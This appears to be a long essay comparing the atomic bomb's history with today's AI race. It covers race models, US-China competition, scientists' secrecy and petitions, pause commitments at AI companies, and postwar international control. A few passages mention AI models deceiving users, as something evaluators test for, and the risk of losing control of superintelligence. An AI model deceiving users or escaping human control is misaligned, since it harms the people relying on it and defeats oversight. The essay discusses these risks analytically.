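Suppose first that two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, and winning is worth *s*, so it gains *s*ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2. Since *s* is never more than 1, the gain never exceeds the loss. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster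 is zero.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/2 in equilibrium. A weak team has little to lose by cutting corners, because it will probably lose anyway. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is 1/3.

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the team that is behind will drop every precaution if that would let it win, because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it sets *s* at 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The average risk rises to 5/12.

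The formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, as does a technology that rewards skill over recklessness. More surprisingly, the race is always safest when competitors know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and *µ* are both low.

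This can be reconciled with the history, in which better information might have prevented a sprint, because the model assumes that every team is already racing and deals with information about who is ahead. In 1942 the Americans didn't know whether Germany was making a serious attempt. A team has no reason to cut corners if it learns that it has no competitor, but it has a strong one if it learns that a competitor is close behind. Unfortunately, the spies and satellites that can reveal whether a rival is racing tend also to reveal how close it is.

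The model also covers only accidents caused by haste, but most of the danger from the bomb came from weapons that worked as intended.

### Are the United States and China racing to the same goal?

Chinese policy documents give little sign of a national sprint to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They saw no Manhattan Project-style investment, and the leadership had not made AGI a national target. The government mainly wanted companies throughout the economy to adopt AI.

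Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, as a serious state project would require.

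The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* finds that a batch of Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

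Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Their agreement with the Transformer article is weaker evidence than it looks, because that article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

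A country with public plans could also have a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they must have a secret programme. Chinese AI developers, by contrast, have so far published some of the best open models in the world. A secret AI project would also be harder to hide than Los Alamos was. Katzke and Futerman expect that superintelligence built with current methods would need massive data centres that other countries could easily observe.

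Some people who warn of a race also profit from the warning. According to a *New Yorker* report repeated by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Such a financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the warnings false.

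An important difference from the German case supports those who worry about China. Germany couldn't have built an atomic bomb without setting out to, because it would have needed huge plants made for that purpose, which it never built. But a company that only wants better commercial models may reach AGI by the same route as one that is aiming for it. So a Chinese company could get there first even if Chinese leaders have no such goal.

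### Would racing make the danger smaller?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should be afraid of racing to build it, though they leave open whether that belief is true. A rival that shared the belief would see an American project as a mortal threat. The rival would keep pace if it could steal the results. Otherwise, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country.

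They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so a country could hold back without being sure that its rival would do the same.

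The result depends heavily on the payoffs. A government that expected to control superintelligence safely might value winning alone at 12 rather than 2. Racing would then be its better choice whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The underlying disagreement is therefore about how likely war and loss of control are, which can't be determined from the game.

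Aschenbrenner made a good counterargument in 2024, that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety at the critical moment. Armstrong's model partly supports this, since the leader in it takes more precautions as its lead grows. But the lead has to be large, and the leader has to be willing to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. A large lead may also be hard to keep. An article in Lawfare points out that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds them up too. It adds that the military AI race has no defined endpoint, whereas the wartime scientists could say what they were racing towards.

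The warning from the two nuclear cases also applies to AI. American officials again have uncertain evidence about a capable rival, and some again treat its ability to race as proof that it is racing. They can check what the rival is doing more easily than Groves could, so a mistake would be harder to excuse. But unlike in the nuclear cases, a rival with no crash programme could still be a serious competitor.

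### The race among companies

The historian Niall Ferguson distinguishes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). The companies know they have rivals, because leading American developers openly say they want to build AGI. They can also test one another's AI systems as soon as they are released, so their situation is close to the case in the model where everyone knows everyone's capability.

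A company that thinks its rivals are careless may decide it should build the technology first. Transformer reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. In the model, an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous. But every team in the model has the same motives, so it doesn't cover a newcomer whose beliefs make it more cautious than the others. Whether such a company makes the race safer depends on how much it influences its rivals and whether it stays cautious while competing.

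Unlike wartime America and Germany, the companies in one country answer to a government that can bind them all at once, so none of them has to hold back alone. Such rules are usually cheaper and safer than entering the race to keep a careless rival from winning it. Opponents argue that the rules would give China the lead. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The strength of the argument depends on the evidence that China is racing, or that it could win without trying to.

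## How scientists tried to hold back before the first bomb was used

Some of the physicists who pushed for an American bomb also tried to limit its consequences. In 1939 and 1940 they worked to keep results out of the journals, and in 1942 a few of them agreed to stop the work if they made a particular finding. One man resigned, and others asked the government, first in a report and then in a petition, not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. A scientist can resign without anyone else's cooperation, but a discovery stays secret only if everyone who has made it keeps quiet, and a petition works only if it persuades the person in charge.

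### Keeping fission out of the journals

Szilard wanted secrecy before anyone knew how to produce a nuclear chain reaction. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In 1936 he gave his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what became of his proposal. Britain's leading physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

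After the discovery of fission, whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons fission releases. Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris could both measure this. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists in New York might soon propose to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they did. Fermi had responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about keeping it quiet. Joliot received no cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

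The Columbia group had found the same thing. Szilard and Teller wanted to hold the results back. Fermi disagreed but accepted that he was outvoted and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers, though the vote couldn't bind anyone in Paris. Ord praises Fermi's deference to the majority as a way around what he calls the unilateralist's curse: if any one of several people can release something alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, even when the rest think it dangerous.

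On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a detailed plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to the journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep such a thing from military experts. Joliot replied within a week that he favoured publishing immediately.

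Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official 1945 account, that Joliot apparently refused to join the secrecy pact because one letter had already appeared in print. Weart found several reasons. The French team thought a bomb was many years away and expected nuclear power first, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for it. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. The team also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were promoting. American news reports also made it look as though the secret was already out.

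On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. The plan to withhold such results failed because one laboratory refused to join, although nearly all the others had agreed.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one predicting that reactors could make the element later named plutonium. When he asked the government's uranium committee to organise censorship, an admiral suggested that the physicists do it themselves. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors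 on his own initiative and got them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on the subject. Breit also promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates, so nobody had to give up credit for their work.

By then German troops were overrunning France. Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the scheme. It was also easier to carry out than the 1939 plan, because a few editors could enforce it and it needed no agreement from abroad.

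### Whether the secrecy made a difference

The best-known claim that Szilard's campaign made a difference concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way.

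In January 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had. In the usual account, which *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats, this measurement led the Germans to drop graphite and depend on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting the supply. Weart thinks Fermi's figure, had he published it, might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

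Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and concluded instead that the graphite Bothe tested really was unsuitable, even though his measurements were wrong. Millibarns measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. For pure carbon, Fermi's 1940 figure was 3.0 and Bothe's was 7.5, while modern data give about 3.2. A German colleague calculated that a reactor would stop working at 7.8. Bothe's figure for the graphite he tested, 9.2, was also too high, by about a fifth. The true figure was about 7.7, because the graphite contained a few parts per million of boron, which Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen discovered a few months later. The German army knew about the boron by February 1942, but still ruled graphite out because it thought purer carbon practically impossible to make. German manufacturers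 had lost their imports of clean American petroleum coke, and the steel industry needed the coke that was left. The Americans themselves only just managed to get pure enough graphite, after they found a Pennsylvania company that made it from exceptionally pure coke.

Fermi's figure would therefore have confirmed Heisenberg's 1939 prediction, which also put carbon at 3 millibarns. Knowing it might have made the Germans look harder for clean graphite, but it wouldn't have supplied any. Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of graphite in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Park and colleagues make the stronger case, so the most famous success of scientific self-censorship looks doubtful.

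Turner's plutonium paper is a slightly better case for secrecy. The Germans worked out the idea by July 1940, only weeks after Turner agreed to wait, but the Soviet Union learned of plutonium only in 1943, through its spies. However, Flerov realised that a secret programme existed because American papers were missing. Katja Grace, in one of the studies Hatz reviewed, credits Szilard's secrecy with limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably prepared the way for the official censorship that followed.

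### A request to pause research on codes

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their joint statement on 5 December did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

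Goldwasser's objection is the same one that Bohr and the French raised in 1939. It was correct then, because German physicists reached the idea of plutonium without Turner's help. Other developers with strong models can presumably find the same weaknesses in a code, and perhaps faster, since they don't need tons of graphite to check an idea.

Breit's committee also never asked anyone to stop working. American physicists continued their experiments with more funding while their papers went unpublished. The companies' response, which limits access without stopping the research, is closer to that precedent than the agency's reported request is.

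Withholding a discovery has a use in cryptography that it lacked in the 1940s, because people can replace a weak code but could not change the physics of uranium. A delay of some months gives them time to replace the code before attackers learn of the weakness. The people who maintain the systems at risk need to know about it, so complete secrecy would defeat the purpose. The nuclear case supports a short delay while a repair is under way, but gives little support to a general pause that only two companies observe.

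### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, and Teller asked them what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough to start this reaction, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for plutonium, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan.

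Compton later recalled that he would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than run a chance of ending humanity. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that they agreed never to make the bomb unless calculations firmly ruled out an explosion of the air or the sea. They had set a condition for stopping in advance, and it was unilateral, since Compton meant to stop whatever Germany did. Stopping would not have removed the danger, though. As Ord points out, a German bomb could have set off the same disaster, so the Americans would have had to find some way to warn their enemy.

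By the time Oppenheimer returned, Hans Bethe had calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. After the war, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that argument.

1. A fire spreads through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it.
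2. The reaction to worry about is nitrogen with nitrogen, because nitrogen is abundant and its nucleus breaks up more easily than oxygen's. The most energetic outcome yields 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Where they were unsure, the three physicists chose the more dangerous assumption. They supposed that every pair of nuclei that hit each other hard enough would react, and that all the energy would stay where it was released.
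3. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so the energy escapes.
4. At every temperature the loss exceeds the gain. The ratio between them, which the report calls the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter and reaches a low of about 1.6 a little above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.
5. No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, or the fast nuclei would fly out of it before they could react. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and at most about 1 per cent would. The Trinity bomb contained 13½ pounds of plutonium.
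6. In a larger hot region, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy, which makes the losses greater again.

Nobody had measured the reaction rate, but the argument needs only an upper limit on it. At the end of their report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed for a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

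They finished the report a year after Trinity, so it can't show what Compton knew when he let the work go on. The number people usually quote for his decision is even weaker evidence. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to Nautilus, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds from the same interview as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he insisted that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

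Bethe is probably right about the number. An upper-limit argument of this kind gives a yes-or-no answer rather than odds, and without measurements of the reaction it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated a chance of three in a million. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations, which would explain why Compton kept worrying. But Bethe's later scorn makes the question sound sillier than it was. In 1991 he called it "absolute nonsense", whereas Bethe (1946) told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the concern was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination.

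### Bravo and the lithium error

Ord worries instead that physicists can be certain and still be wrong. His example is the Bravo test of 1954, which yielded three times the roughly 5 megatons Los Alamos had predicted.

The bomb's solid fuel combined deuterium with lithium, which has two common isotopes. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. They had removed much of it, though a good deal remained. A sufficiently fast neutron also splits lithium-7, into helium, tritium and another neutron. The explosion supplied enormous numbers of fast neutrons, so the lithium-7 produced extra tritium and left the neutrons free to cause more reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

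Ord argues that the same community made this mistake with more time and better knowledge of fusion than it had in 1942, so nobody should have put the chance of an error in the ignition calculation below one in a hundred. This is too pessimistic. Los Alamos was trying to predict Bravo's yield as accurately as it could, and a best guess can miss in either direction, whereas LA-602 was designed to exaggerate the danger at every step and still found none. But Bravo does show that experts can leave out a reaction that matters, and exaggerating the reactions they include doesn't protect against that. Konopinski and his colleagues did check several other reactions, including nitrogen with the hydrogen in steam.

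Ord's practical complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the few people who checked whether the bomb was safe to build also wanted it built, and they worked in secret with no outside review. He suggests that the project should have paid one team to find the strongest reasons for stopping and had a second team work through the problem independently.

### Pause conditions at AI companies

Several AI companies have adopted stopping conditions of their own. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also requires safeguards for dangerous capabilities, but the company may adjust the requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's restraint is therefore partly conditional on its rivals' restraint.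 In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Under Compton's condition, the work would have stopped if the physicists had found that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This was plausible because they could settle the question by calculation, and nobody stood to gain from ignoring a bad answer, since a burning atmosphere would have killed the winners of the war along with the losers.

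AI has neither. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon or deceives its users, but they can't calculate an upper limit on what an untested model might do. A developer that pauses is also certain to lose customers and investors, and its competitors may dispute the danger it is trying to avoid. Even if it is right about the danger, its pause could protect nobody if another company goes ahead. This is a serious argument for an agreement that binds all the companies, and it explains why a unilateral promise is hard to keep. But the argument was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

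The history doesn't show whether people honour a stopping condition when it means giving up something they want, because Compton's calculation came out favourably and he never had to give up the bomb. Ord's proposal for a separate team to look for reasons to stop does apply to AI, since it needs neither an equation nor a rival's consent.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British group because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. By his later account, he was shocked to hear Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British group, told him that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home. American security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Russians. He left on condition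 that he not tell his colleagues why.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained why others who shared his doubts had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, so they put off their objections until afterwards. Some feared for their careers.

His resignation had no visible effect on the bomb project. It lost one physicist among thousands, and he didn't share his reasons with the people they might have influenced. He had far more influence later, as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

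An AI researcher who resigns today can usually say so in public, and companies compete so hard for experts that losing several at once would hurt them. But Rotblat left weapons work altogether and moved to medical physics, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competing company.

### The Franck report and the Szilard petition

When Roosevelt decided to pursue the bomb in 1941, he reserved questions of policy for a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. By the spring of 1945, many at the Chicago laboratory were talking mainly about policy. They had nearly finished their part of the work, and Germany had surrendered.

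A committee of seven under James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize, completed a report on 11 June. Szilard and Seaborg were members. They argued mainly that other countries would have bombs within a few years whatever America kept secret, so America's safety after the war would depend on an international agreement, which would require trust. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust and start an arms race. The committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, America might use the weapon with international approval. But if an agreement looked unlikely, the committee advised putting off even the demonstration, because revealing the bomb would start the race sooner.

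Franck took the report to Washington for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, but didn't get to see him and left it with his staff. Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had overlooked the lives a quick end to the war would save. It isn't clear that Stimson ever read the report.

Stimson's advisory group on the bomb, the Interim Committee, asked its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether a harmless demonstration could make Japan surrender. On 16 June they replied that they could propose none likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". A demonstration bomb might fail, and Japan's leaders might not be impressed by an explosion that harmed nobody. The panel added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military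 situation in Japan", although their firm answer had depended on it.

In a petition dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard and 69 others asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Even then, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibility, because a country that set the precedent might open an era of devastation. Teller declined to sign. Ord reports that Teller thought using the bomb in combat might help people see how terrible it was and so make nuclear peace more likely.

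Many Chicago scientists shared the signers' reluctance. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 46 per cent chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and only 15 per cent chose whatever use would be militarily most effective. But the poll's wording was loose enough that some officials could have counted Hiroshima as the demonstration.

Truman never saw the petition. It went from Szilard to Compton and then up the Army's chain of command to Groves, who held it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. The order to use the bomb had gone out on 25 July. The Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' public warning to Japan on 26 July, didn't mention a new weapon. Ord writes that the petition went through James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it, but Szilard's argument with Byrnes was in May, when Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know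 what it had got for two billion dollars.

Both documents had to be delivered by officials who disagreed with them, and secrecy kept the scientists who wrote them from going to anyone else. AI's critics can take their objections straight to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop the pause commitments, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic went public the day after the statement appeared, in the largest share offering on record.

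Publicity removes the obstacle that stopped Szilard's petition, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. The atomic scientists had their first clear political success after August 1945, when they could speak openly and had a specific bill to oppose, the first on peacetime control of atomic energy. Szilard's petition had also been specific, asking one man to make a single decision. The statement about Anthropic's character gives its readers less to agree to. Its supporters include both safety researchers and people who want AI developed faster, and the two groups would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do next.

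## Monopoly, international control and deterrence

For part of 1946 the United States officially pursued the kind of agreement the Franck committee had wanted, which would have required the country to give up its monopoly on the bomb. Some Americans wanted instead to use the monopoly in diplomacy or even in a war. The monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949.

### What the monopoly was worth

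The American arsenal was very small. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, while Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 and 110. The lower figures look more reliable, because in April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The Army Air Forces had asked Groves for at least 123 bombs little more than a month after Nagasaki.

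Almost nobody knew these numbers. In January 1949 Senator McMahon, the new chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said publicly that he didn't know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

The bomb also gave less leverage than officials had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line with the Soviet Union until late 1945, when he realised the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations and turned to cooperation. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) concludes that the weapon was too powerful to use to influence the changes of those years. Communist governments took over much of eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, while only the United States had the bomb. The monopoly may have discouraged an attack on western Europe, which the shrunken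 American army couldn't have stopped. But American military planners generally thought the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war anyway.

Groves usually said the monopoly would last twenty years. He was secretly buying up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97 per cent of world output. He thought the Soviet Union had only poor ore and lacked the technology to use it quickly. His forecast persuaded Truman, and hardly anyone could question it because the buying was a state secret. Bush and Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to how long the monopoly lasted.

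### Why the United States didn't strike first

Several generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and some civilians agreed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would destroy Soviet nuclear facilities with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted the American plan for international control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though known as a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war. He reasoned that the two powers would fight sooner or later, and that the war would be far worse once both had the bomb.

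The military case for a strike on the Soviet Union was poor. The United States had few bombs and struggled to assemble and deliver them, and its planners didn't know where to aim. The Soviet army would probably have responded by occupying much of Europe for at least a year. The American public also wanted soldiers brought home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was un-American.

Complacency also helped to keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for years saw no need to hurry, and many opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have been a realistic option if officials had had a more accurate and more alarming picture of Soviet progress, and better information about Soviet nuclear sites. Members of Congress began to discuss preventive war more openly only in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

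### Bohr's appeal and the Acheson-Lilienthal report

Niels Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling it before the bomb was ready. He met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to urge them to do so. Roosevelt avoided disagreeing with people to their faces, so Bohr left believing he had made an impression, but the meeting had mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so Roosevelt would have given away little by confirming that it existed. But Bohr had no plan for inspections or for disposing of weapons.

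Others supplied the details after the war. In November 1945 Bush proposed proceeding in stages, starting with exchanges of basic science, then adding inspections, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. The next month Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American position, Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, largely shaped their plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

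The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to make bombs and inspectors check their plants. Much of the equipment that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to track the material through every plant and guess what each government intended. A government could also build everything it needed legally and then break its promise.

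Under their plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium mines and refineries, and any other plants that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could keep only activities the consultants considered safe, such as running power stations on fuel the authority supplied. A national uranium mine would then be a violation in itself, whatever its stated purpose, so other countries would learn of the danger when mining began, long before there was a bomb.

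The authority would also do research, including on weapons. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants worried that inspectors wouldn't know enough to recognise a new threat. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

The plan depended partly on a technical mistake. The consultants thought the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for weapons but still usable in power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this isn't technically possible. Within two weeks of publication, public doubts led the Department of State to clarify, in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), how much safety denaturing would provide.

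The consultants admitted that their plan would end the American monopoly sooner, because the authority would need American knowledge and eventually American plants to run the system. In a passage of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* about the transition, they argued that the monopoly would inevitably disappear anyway.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. His version left mining and refining largely to private companies, under inspection or licence. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and proposed that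 no country be able to veto the punishment.

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. Baruch made removing the veto a central demand, but removing it would have made little practical difference. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built bombs, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other powers could go to war without the Council's permission. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, both criticised Baruch's insistence on removing the veto. By then he had told the American public how important it was, which made it hard for him to compromise.

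The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep making bombs until late in the process. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its ore supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

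Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs with little assurance that nobody else was building any. The commission backed Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, its abstention amounted to a veto. The talks dragged on until November 1949.

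### Why international control failed

A gentler plan than Baruch's would probably also have failed to bring atomic weapons under international control. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and even the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have put Soviet mines under foreign ownership. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Some people blame the American offer for the failure because it would have preserved American dominance for years. Wu adds that American negotiators relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed, which is a fair criticism of Baruch.

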